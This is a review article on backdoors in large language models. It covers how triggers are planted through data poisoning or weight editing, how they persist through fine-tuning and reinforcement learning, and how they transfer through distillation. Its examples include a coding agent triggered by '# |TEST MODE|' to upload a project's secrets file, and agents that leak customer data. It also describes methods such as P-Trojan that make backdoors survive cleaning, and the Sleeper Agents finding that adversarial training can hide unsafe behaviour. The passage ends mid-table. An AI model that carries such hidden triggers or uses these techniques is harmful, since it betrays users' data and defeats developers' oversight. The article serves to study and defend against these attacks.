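# Formal guarantees and empirical evidence about backdoors in large language models

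## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what would a guarantee about one say?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a condition an attacker has chosen. This condition is called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers questions and writes code much as any other model would, so ordinary use is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

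A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights the way a programmer might find a malicious line in source code. Research on backdoors began in computer vision. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies from 2017 that planted backdoors in image classifiers by altering training data, and later work that applied the idea to text.

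Some researchers prove theorems about what an attacker or a defender can achieve, while others plant backdoors in real models and measure what happens. Both groups say that a backdoor "survives" or that a defence "removes" it, but they often mean different things by these words, so the terms need careful definition.

### A running example

Zhan and colleagues study a coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a user. Their trigger is the comment `# |TEST MODE|`, which an attacker could place in a file that the agent will later read. In their example, the agent has opened a short Python script that prints random numbers. The agent's next command runs the script if the trigger is absent, but if the trigger appears at the end of one line, the next command performs the target behaviour, which is to upload the project's `.env` file, where developers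 commonly keep passwords and access keys, to a server the attacker controls.

Two rates describe how well such a backdoor works. Write π for the model, x for an ordinary input, x ⊕ δ for the same input with the trigger δ inserted, and a\* for the target behaviour. Then:

- attack success rate = probability that π(x ⊕ δ) = a\*
- false triggering rate = probability that π(x) = a\*

An attacker wants the first to be high and the second to be close to zero. If the second were high, developers would quickly notice the unwanted behavior. For example, when Zhan and colleagues dropped one term from their method for strengthening the backdoor, the resulting model issued the upload command on 99% of inputs without the comment.

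A backdoor with a low false triggering rate can still harm the model's performance on clean inputs. Planting the backdoor in the study's largest model, which has 30 billion weights, cut the number of software tasks it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. Researchers therefore report performance on clean inputs separately.

The formulas above define probabilities over all the inputs an agent might encounter. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the attack success rate as the fraction of triggered test examples that produce the target. Experiments always report this fraction. For example, Zhan and colleagues used 100 partly completed coding sessions with the comment and 100 matching sessions without it, and let the model continue each one once.

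A trigger can be a fixed string or a broader pattern in the input. Examples in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) include the meaningless word "cf" at the start of a film review, full stops changed to exclamation marks, and a question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English. Some triggers are spread over several turns of a conversation. Because triggers vary this much, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, prefer to think of them as a class of conditional patterns.

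### How a backdoor gets in

Most studies assume poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training examples. In Zhao and colleagues' formulation, training minimises the sum of the model's error on clean examples, measured against the correct answers, and its error on triggered examples, measured against the attacker's answer. The model therefore learns its task and the backdoor together. Zhan and colleagues built 2,345 pairs of training examples. Each pair shows the same coding session in two versions, one with the comment and the upload command and one with no comment and a normal response. The clean versions teach the model to respond normally when the comment is absent.

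An attacker who has the weights can also change them directly. Zhou and colleagues describe one method that alters only the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Another puts the backdoor in deeper layers because later fine-tuning mostly changes the top ones. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern open models.

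An attacker could also insert a backdoor by supplying the random numbers that training uses to, for example, set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. The attacker could leave the data and training code untouched, so an audit of either would find nothing wrong. This possibility has so far mattered more in cryptographic theory than in experiments on language models.

An attacker's technique is distinct from the attacker's position. In the running example, the attacker trains the model privately on poisoned data and then hands over the finished weights, so the developer never sees a poisoned example. This is a supplied-model attack, and inspecting one's own training data is no defence against it. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do and which software surrounds the model, but has no access to the developer's data.

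### How developers reuse models

Few developers train a large model from scratch. They usually adapt existing weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the agent earns full marks for resolving a software issue and partial marks for a patch that resembles the correct one. Neither stage is likely to include the attacker's comment, so neither directly corrects the upload. If the backdoor weakens, that is a side effect of the model learning other things. A backdoor's survival through such training is called persistence.

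A backdoor may also pass from one model to another. Researchers call this transfer. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's text or on the teacher's scores for each possible next token (its logits). Merging combines the weights of several models into one.

Adapters are small add-ons to a larger model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W′ = W + AB. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and A and B have an inner dimension of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Anyone can permanently merge the adapter into the model by adding AB to W, which leaves no separate component to inspect. Li and colleagues note that people commonly share both adapters and merged weights publicly, and they list distributing a malicious adapter as a separate attack.

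Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, shows how far this reuse goes in a commercial product. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released openly. Cursor continued the training on mostly code, added a short supervised phase, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. It had chosen Kimi K2.5 based on running costs, speed, and evaluations of programming knowledge, state tracking and how well the model predicted Cursor's own code. Those evaluations measure competence and would not reveal a trigger.

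Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch post. A developer found the name within hours in a model identifier that Cursor's interface returned, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot then confirmed the connection and described it as part of an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights. By November 2026 Cursor had told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

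This episode shows that customers can depend on weights whose origin they do not know, though nothing in it points to a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then pass it into further products without disclosing where it came from. Their concern is with China, but the same is true of weights from any supplier. The figure of a quarter offers little reassurance, because it measures computation and not how much of the base model's behaviour remained.

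### Five claims that need different evidence

A customer of such a product might want assurance that it contains no backdoor. The vendor might reply that it ran a detection tool, or that its own training would have removed anything harmful. These are three different claims. A proof of any of them must hold for every trigger, attacker or training run in some set. An experiment tests only a sample from that set, usually a small one chosen by the experimenters.

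| Claim | What a proof must quantify over | What an experiment samples |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor exists in this model | Every trigger and every target behaviour within stated sets | A list of candidate strings, a few harmful behaviours, some prompts |
| A test can detect a backdoor | Every attacker in a stated class, plus honest training runs for the false alarms | Models with backdoors from known attacks, and a batch of clean models |
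| A search can recover the trigger | Every trigger that such an attacker could plant | Triggers that the experimenters planted |
| A repair has removed the backdoor | Every trigger that might still work in the repaired model | The known trigger, before and after the repair |
| The backdoor will survive further training | Every training run the developer might carry out: data, length, settings, random seed | A few runs on chosen data |

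The first claim, that no trigger exists, is hard to state properly. Taken literally, it is false for many agents that follow instructions, because a comment telling the agent to upload the `.env` file may work on a model that nobody has tampered with. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding attacks that act only through the input and never change the weights. A proof of absence needs a similar boundary. It has to specify a set of triggers that excludes plain requests, a set of target behaviours, and a rate above which the behaviour counts. A certificate is a proof that a stated behaviour holds for every attack within such a limit, and it does not cover anything beyond the limit.

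A detector only has to decide whether a given model contains a backdoor. A guarantee must also limit how often it flags clean models, since a detector that flags every model never misses a backdoor. The guarantee must state whether the detector has white-box access, which includes the weights, or black-box access, which allows only queries and answers. If a detector catches 95 of 100 models that researchers built with published attacks, that is good evidence that it works against those attacks. It is much weaker evidence that it works against an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the defence. Cryptographers have also described settings in which no efficient test works.

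Recovering the trigger usually also confirms that the backdoor exists, because anyone who has the comment can insert it and watch the agent upload the file. But a scan of the weights might detect that something is wrong without revealing which comment triggers the behaviour. It can also be unclear whether a trigger has been recovered, since a search may return a string that works but differs from the one the attacker planted. Experimenters can check this by measuring selectivity, which is the rate at which the exact trigger produces the target behaviour minus the average rate for other, similar strings. The similar strings serve as a negative control, meaning that they should not produce the behaviour. Recovering the exact trigger does not rule out a second one.

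A claim that a backdoor has been removed is about one repaired model, and it is hard to prove for most of the same reasons that absence is. Experimenters insert the trigger comment before and after the repair and compare the attack success rates. A real defender does not know the comment and cannot run even this test. The result also depends on how low the rate must fall to count as removal. In one of Zhan and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20%, so the backdoor was weaker but still worked some of the time.

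The last claim is much stronger with "will" than with "can". A single training run after which the agent still uploads the file proves that a backdoor can survive, but the claim that it will survive covers every run the developer might choose. Zhan and colleagues' main experiment used one comment, one upload command, three sizes of model, and one training recipe of 3,000 supervised updates followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. It shows that the backdoor can survive in that setting, but leaves open whether longer or different training would eliminate it.

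### Why nobody can test every trigger

Inserting every possible short string into a file and checking whether the agent misbehaves is not a practical way to prove that a backdoor is absent, because there are too many strings to test. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible triggers that are exactly five tokens long. At a million tests a second, the search would take 10¹⁹ seconds, or roughly 3 × 10¹¹ years, which is more than twenty times the age of the universe. A sixth token would multiply the time by another 100,000.

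Random sampling does little better. A billion random five-token strings would have a chance of about one in 10¹⁶ of including one particular trigger.

The count also understates how much testing is needed. It includes only one test per string, but if a backdoor fires on 20% of triggered inputs, a single test with the right comment would miss it 80% of the time. It also leaves out triggers that are a writing style or a pattern across several messages, which no finite list of strings could cover.

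The calculation assumes that the tester treats every string as equally likely and learns nothing from a failed test, so it does not show that finding a trigger is impossible. A defender with the weights can use them to guide the search, and strings close to the planted trigger may partly work, which would help narrow it. Any argument that a model is free of backdoors has to rest on this kind of structure in the model's weights or responses, or on knowledge of how the model was made.

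## Do backdoors survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Further training might remove a backdoor even when the developer cannot test every trigger, because neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones. In experiments, training on clean data has removed some backdoors almost entirely but left others working on every triggered input.

### Early experiments

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model that developers adapted to classify text. They used five rare letter pairs, such as "cf" and "mn", as triggers to make the model label a negative film review as positive. They then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews for three passes through the data, as an unsuspecting user would. Rare triggers suit an attacker because the user's data rarely contain them, so fine-tuning barely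 changes the numbers that represent them.

The study compared ordinary backdoors, made by training the model on poisoned examples, with prepared backdoors, made by a method that also accounts for the user's later training and is designed to help the backdoor survive it. When the attacker had the user's own training data, both kinds survived completely. When the attacker had only different reviews, from the film website IMDb, the ordinary backdoor flipped 14.5% of negative reviews after fine-tuning and the prepared one flipped 99.8%. A model with no backdoor mislabelled 4.2% of reviews containing the triggers. When the attacker had reviews from Yelp or Amazon instead of IMDb, the ordinary backdoor still flipped 100% of negative reviews.

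The user's training settings also affected how well backdoors survived. Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to two and a half times its usual value and used smaller batches. These changes reduced the success rate of their most resilient prepared backdoor from 100% to 52.8% in the IMDb test. They suggested that very aggressive fine-tuning could be a countermeasure, although it lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by two percentage points.

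In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in large language models and then applied safety training meant to remove harmful behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour better. This is plausible when the developer does not know the trigger, because adversarial training can correct only the behaviour it provokes.

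One of these backdoors made the model insert security flaws into code. Zhan and colleagues note that it stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after this training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could reflect noise or improved coding ability.

### Coding agents through both stages of training

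Zhan and colleagues tested whether their `# |TEST MODE|` backdoor survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The attacker planted the backdoor with 1,000 training updates. The developer then fine-tuned for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean coding sessions, nearly five passes through the data, and ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The attacker's data and the developer's fine-tuning data shared no software tasks, though different tasks could come from the same code repository.

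Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 triggered test sessions. The table shows the attack success rate after that training. In the "random place" tests, the comment could appear in any suitable message in the session. In the "earliest place" tests, it appeared in the first suitable message, when the agent had done little work.

| Model | Backdoor | Random place, after fine-tuning | Random place, after reinforcement learning | Earliest place, after fine-tuning | Earliest place, after reinforcement learning |
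|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | Prepared | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 7B | Prepared | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 30B | Prepared | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then left what remained almost unchanged. Most of the changes during reinforcement learning were one or two sessions out of 100, which could easily be chance. The rises from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42% are larger, but Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know what caused them or whether they would recur. Whenever they checked during reinforcement learning, the agent never issued the upload command in the 100 matching sessions without the comment, so a developer watching it do ordinary work would have seen nothing wrong.

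Reinforcement learning may have had so little effect partly because it changed the weights far less than fine-tuning did. It used a hundredth of the learning rate and a twentieth as many updates. The experiment therefore does not show what reinforcement learning would do at the scale Cursor used on Kimi K2.5.

The 30B results are also less realistic than the 7B results. Planting the backdoor damaged the 30B model's coding, and the developer's training did not repair it. The version with the ordinary backdoor ended up solving only 14 of 300 software tasks, so a developer who ran this benchmark would probably have rejected it. The 7B model improved during the developer's training, from 13 tasks solved to 27, and still issued the upload command in a fifth of triggered sessions.

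Zhan and colleagues also continued training the 7B model that had the ordinary backdoor. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. They then ran two continuations from a point near the end of that run. With the same data, the rate stayed at 16% over 800 more updates. With 4,871 sessions that the developer had not used before, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new data may have caused the drop, but the second continuation was also longer and used sessions in which the agent had failed its task. The study does not establish whether the model remained good at coding after this training.

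For the prepared backdoor, the attacker trained the model a little more before releasing it, using their own clean coding sessions as a stand-in for the developer's data. The attacker did this to strengthen the backdoor and make ordinary training less likely to work against it. The extra training did not noticeably reduce coding performance. After both stages, the ordinary and prepared 7B models each solved 27 of 300 tasks.

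### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a model more than once as their needs change. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this setting in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, with three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that classified film reviews. The attacker used 2,000 poisoned examples to make the models refuse to answer when a review ended with a trigger string of 3 to 15 tokens.

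The user then trained the model in two rounds, making three passes through the data in each. The first round used 5,000 clean film reviews, as a developer might to clean up a suspect model. The second used 5,000 mathematics problems and 467 programming problems. For the two larger models, the user also mixed 2,000 clean reviews into the second round, a common way to keep a model from forgetting an earlier task.

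The next table compares three ways of choosing the trigger for those larger models. The attacker can use rare words, search for a trigger that works best at release, or search for one that would survive later training, which Cui and colleagues call P-Trojan.

| Model | Trigger | At release | After film reviews | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
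| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chosen for success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Chosen for success at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The setting of these experiments favoured P-Trojan in one respect. In the first round, the user cleans the model with data from the same task the attacker poisoned, and P-Trojan chooses a trigger for which training on that task also tends to reinforce the backdoor. Cui and colleagues nevertheless present this round as the worst case for the attacker. When the user left film reviews out of the second round, the attack success rate on the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and its accuracy on clean reviews was 81% instead of 88%. Reversing the two rounds made little difference, and 98% of attacks still worked at the end.

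The study also reports "persistence", the final attack success rate divided by the rate at release, which can make a weak attack look strong. One attack that edited the weights directly scored 98% because its success rate fell only from 53% at release to 52% at the end. The 53% is hard to interpret because the study reports no false triggering rate for this attack. If the target was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor might produce it on about half of all reviews. The study also does not give the number of triggered test inputs, so the precision of these percentages is unclear.

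### Agents in which little eroded

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that backdoors could survive almost intact even when the attacker made no special preparation. Their first setting was τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop or an airline. The trigger was a privacy notice with a particular reference code in a customer's record, and the target behaviour was to send the customer's details to the attacker. They planted the backdoor by poisoning half the examples in a training set.

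They then fine-tuned the model on up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from airline tasks and the rest general examples of using software tools. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on 25 airline tasks, each run three times. In another version of the test, they trained only a LoRA adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, and the rate stayed at 100%.

The second setting was WebArena, in which an agent completes tasks on websites. The trigger, a hidden passage about web accessibility, made the agent send the user's goal to a remote server. The attacker poisoned a quarter of the training examples. Fine-tuning on a clean version of the same dataset left the attack success rate at 100% in a test of 165 tasks, each run twice.

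Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning separately, on a 7B model whose training data contained 5% poisoned examples. After three passes over 200 clean shop tasks, the agent completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%. Its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training. Even if it had, an agent that leaked a customer's details could still have earned the reward, which depended only on completing the task.

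### Why the results differ

The amount and intensity of training explain part of the gap. In τ-Bench, the largest round of full fine-tuning used roughly 310 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the developer removed more of the backdoor after running three times as many updates as the attacker, at the same learning rate. Gentle training explains the WebArena result less well, because those experiments used similar learning rates for poisoning and cleaning.

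The studies also measured attack success differently. Zhan and colleagues let the agent produce one response after the trigger and checked whether it was the upload command. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task. If an agent met the trigger at ten steps and had an independent 20% chance of leaking data at each, it would leak data in about 89% of tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A 20% rate in the first study and a 90% rate in the second could therefore reflect backdoors of similar strength.

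Trigger placement can change the result even when the weights are identical. In the 7B coding agent, the ordinary backdoor worked in 20% of sessions when the trigger comment appeared in a random place and in 2% when it appeared in the earliest place. A tester who tried only the earliest place might have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. In an earlier experiment on the same model with a different data split, Zhan and colleagues found that the backdoor worked more often with the comment in the earliest place (51%) than in a random place (40%). After reinforcement learning, the rates were 70% and 44%.

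In that earlier experiment, the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, and the ordinary backdoor survived fine-tuning at 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were fully separate. The overlap may have helped the backdoor survive, but copied examples are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the data for planting the backdoor and the developer's fine-tuning data had only two complete sessions in common.

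Whether a backdoor appears to survive fine-tuning also depends on how similar the test tasks are to the poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 3B model using shop tasks with 5% poisoned examples. It worked on 47% of shop tasks but only 1% of airline tasks, with no further training between the two tests. If the developer had fine-tuned the model and then tested only airline tasks, the low rate would have looked like successful removal. In a 7B model, the same change of task lowered the rate only from 99.7% to 82%.

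Persistence does not simply rise or fall with model size. Of the three models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the middle-sized one retained the ordinary backdoor best. They found a clearer relationship between persistence and the backdoor's strength before the developer's training, which they measured by the probability that the model gave to the upload command. Across variants of one model, the attack success rate after the same fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. This may help explain why backdoors persisted in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, where poisoned examples made up a quarter or half of the training data.

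### Ordinary and prepared backdoors

A developer could test whether its usual training removes backdoors by planting one in a spare copy of the model, running the training and measuring how often the backdoor still works. If the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4%, the developer might reasonably be reassured.

Cui and colleagues compared backdoors in a 1.5B model, including two with the same target behaviour, proportion of poisoned examples and trigger length. Both worked on 100% of triggered inputs at release. After identical training on clean film reviews, one worked on 4% and the other still worked on 100%. A developer who had tested only the first would have wrongly concluded that this training also largely removes the second, and could not have predicted the difference from the success rates at release.

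The 4% figure comes from one backdoor under one training procedure. Testing more backdoors of the same ordinary kind would make the estimate for that kind more precise, but we would still learn little about backdoors from an attacker who had planned for the training. Such an attacker does not need to know the procedure in detail. The attacker in Kurita et al. used reviews from another website, and the attacker in Zhan et al. used coding sessions from other tasks.

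Preparing a backdoor for fine-tuning does not guarantee that it survives, either. In the 3B agent, Zhan and colleagues' method raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning only from 8% to 21%. When they left out the part of the method that strengthens the backdoor, the rate in the 7B agent was 5%, lower than the 20% for an unprepared backdoor. They also adapted P-Trojan to the 7B coding agent, using the earlier, overlapping data. Its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. Combining the two methods gave 100%.

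A developer who wants evidence about prepared backdoors therefore has to test prepared backdoors, ideally ones designed with its own training procedure in mind. Experiments so far have tested these backdoors incompletely. Zhan and colleagues came closest to eliminating the backdoor in their agents by continuing training on unused coding sessions, which cut the attack success rate from 17% to 2%, but they tried this only on the ordinary backdoor. The prepared backdoor in the same model still worked on 74% of triggered sessions after the main round of fine-tuning, and it is unknown how far the extra training would have reduced that rate.

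## Do backdoors pass to other models through distillation, merging or adapters?

Fine-tuning starts from the weights that an attacker altered, so part of a backdoor could survive it. In distillation, the student has its own weights and learns only from the teacher's answers or probabilities. A backdoor can reach the student only if this training material contains some information about it.

### Training on text and training on logits

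A student can train on the teacher's text or on its logits. Write p_T and p_S for the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The two methods minimise:

- text: −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ), where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t
- logits: Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)], where v runs over the whole vocabulary

The second quantity is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

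Suppose a backdoor makes the teacher refuse any request that contains a rare string, and the teacher also refuses 0.1% of ordinary requests. If the developer trains a student on the teacher's responses to 3,000 prompts that don't contain the string, the training text will include about three refusals, none caused by the backdoor. The student could learn this text perfectly without learning the backdoor, and a person who read all of it would find nothing suspicious.

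The teacher's logits may reveal more than its written answers. Suppose a word in an ordinary prompt slightly resembles the trigger and raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 2%. The teacher will still answer normally 98 times out of 100, but the logits show the 2% every time. A student could estimate the same probabilities from text if the teacher wrote enough answers to the same prompts, but it would need far more examples than with logits.

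### The same backdoor through four channels

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained a 1.7B Qwen teacher and a 4B Gemma teacher to refuse with a fixed sentence whenever a trigger appeared. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts. Each then taught one student of its own size and one smaller student.

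The training material was either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, or 3,000 sequences of numbers. The students learned from either the teacher's text or its logits, which gave four channels. The table shows how often the students refused when the three common words that made up the trigger, "name", "difference" and "many", were scattered through the prompt.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Questions, text | Questions, logits |
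|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 2% | 2% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on text refused 0% to 3% of triggered prompts, about as often as before distillation. Students trained on logits over ordinary questions refused 19% to 85.5%. Three rarer triggers, "BadMagic" and two five-digit numbers, transferred less well through logits, with refusal rates of 6.5% to 46%. No trigger produced a refusal rate above 5.5% in students trained on text.

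Text can pass on other things a teacher has learned. In a parallel experiment, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on exam questions and distilled them into students using unrelated material. The smallest Qwen student's score on a science exam rose from 50% to 57% after it trained on text from such a teacher, compared with 49% after it trained on text from a teacher with no exam training. Their explanation is that exam training changes a teacher's answers in many contexts, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

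A language model classified each response as a refusal or not, regardless of wording. By this measure, the backdoor often passed to the students through the logits. But no student produced the teacher's fixed sentence, so an exact-match test would have given a success rate of 0% throughout. Some students' refusals included a made-up reason, such as that "BadMagic" was not a valid keyword in a database query, so these students might refuse after any odd string. The study did not test similar strings, and it ran most conditions only once.

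### Triggers built from common words

The idea of using common words came from De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They first used logits to distill six Llama 2 models with existing backdoors on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The backdoors were meant to make the models answer harmful requests, but the students answered only 0.7% to 5.7% of these requests when the trigger was present, at most three percentage points more than without it. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so distillation gave the students little information about them.

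De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger from words that are common separately but seldom occur together. For the Alpaca dataset, they chose "following", "given" and "sentence". Each appears in 3,700 to 5,500 instructions, but all three appear together in only 128. The teacher therefore behaves normally on almost the whole dataset, but each word alone shifts the teacher's logits slightly towards the target behaviour. The student can learn these small shifts separately, and they add up when all three words appear.

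When the backdoor was meant to make models answer in French, a Llama 3 student did so on 62.8% of prompts with this trigger and 1.9% of prompts without it. When the backdoor was meant to make models answer harmful requests, the rates were 23.9% and 1.9%. This second backdoor transferred better when the attacker also prepared for other datasets, reaching 59.9% in one student.

To test their explanation, they removed from the distillation data every instruction containing any of the three words, then gradually put these instructions back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as their share of the data rose. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because these were by far the most numerous.

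The attacker does not have to guess the developer's dataset exactly. The French backdoor designed for Alpaca still worked on 50.2% of triggered prompts after distillation on programming tasks, but on only 13.4% after distillation on user conversations and 10.6% after distillation on mathematics.

Some of the high success rates are misleading, however, because distillation had mostly made the students less safe in general. One Qwen student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A Mistral student taught by a Llama 2 model answered 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so the trigger did not raise the rate.

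### Why the two studies differ

Mansurov and colleagues describe the earlier work by De Muri and colleagues as distillation on text, but it used logits. Both studies therefore found that triggers made from common words can pass through logits, and only Mansurov and colleagues also tested distillation on text.

The two studies' results differ for rare triggers. Both used "BadMagic", which worked on 0.7% of triggered prompts in De Muri et al.'s student and on 11% to 41.5% in the four students that Mansurov et al. trained on logits over questions. One likely reason is that De Muri et al.'s teacher had a weaker backdoor. It gave harmful answers to only 23.3% of triggered requests, while Mansurov et al.'s teachers, which were backdoored to refuse, refused nearly all of them. But the teacher's strength can't fully explain the difference, because another of De Muri et al.'s teachers had a success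 rate of 93.3% and its student's was only 2%.

The target behaviour may also matter. Safety training already teaches models to refuse, so a student may learn a tendency to refuse more easily than a tendency to answer harmful requests. The models and training data also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### When the developer's prompts contain the trigger

An attacker who supplies the teacher may also be able to plant triggered prompts in the distillation data, for example by publishing a dataset alongside the model. The teacher's responses to those prompts will then contain the target behaviour, so distilling on text no longer gives the student much protection.

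Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested this using uncommon words that fit naturally into a request as triggers. In their example, a student refuses to say where to "order" drugs online but answers when the request uses "procure". When 2% of prompts contained the trigger, a 3-billion-weight Llama student gave harmful answers to 56.7% of triggered requests after training on text and 61.7% after ordinary training on logits.

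The rate rose to 89.2% with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. Without the trigger, this method produced more harmful answers (15.8%, compared with 6.7% for text), though that figure varied widely between measurements. When 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, on-policy distillation gave success rates of 31.7% to 71.7% across four teacher–student pairs.

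Fu and colleagues also averaged the teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean versions of each prompt, on a logarithmic scale, to remove the difference between them. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger, which is good evidence that the backdoor passed through the teacher's probabilities. A developer would need to know the trigger to make these pairs of prompts.

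### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data?

If the distillation data contain the trigger, a student could learn a backdoor from those examples even if it inherits nothing else from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Inherited or Learned?* to distinguish backdoors learned this way from those inherited from the teacher.

They planted a backdoor in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with 3 to 4 billion weights. The trigger was "tq" and the target was a fixed refusal. In some teachers' training data, the trigger appeared between random words, and in others' it came at the end of the instruction. They then distilled each teacher into a student with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, using both text and logits. The trigger appeared in 150 (5%) of the 3,000 distillation prompts.

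The researchers tested every model on 120 new instructions. They tried each instruction with "tq", with six control strings of the same length (zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq), and with nothing added.

The Qwen teachers with randomly placed triggers refused 96% of instructions containing "tq" and, on average, 51% of those containing a control string. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the selectivity:

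- teacher: 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45
- student: 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03

The trigger "tq" worked on the teachers 96% of the time, but another odd pair of letters also worked about half the time. The students refused slightly more often with an odd string than with none, but they responded no differently to "tq" than to other odd strings.

Selectivity can also fall when a student inherits a backdoor but responds to other strings more often than its teacher. The Gemma students with randomly placed triggers still refused 79% of instructions containing "tq". Their selectivity fell partly because they refused 26% of instructions with control strings, compared with 14% for their teachers. Readers therefore need both rates to interpret a change in selectivity.

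Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without any teacher. They used human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones, so any backdoor in these students must have come from the examples. The table gives average selectivity over three versions of each teacher.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
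|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

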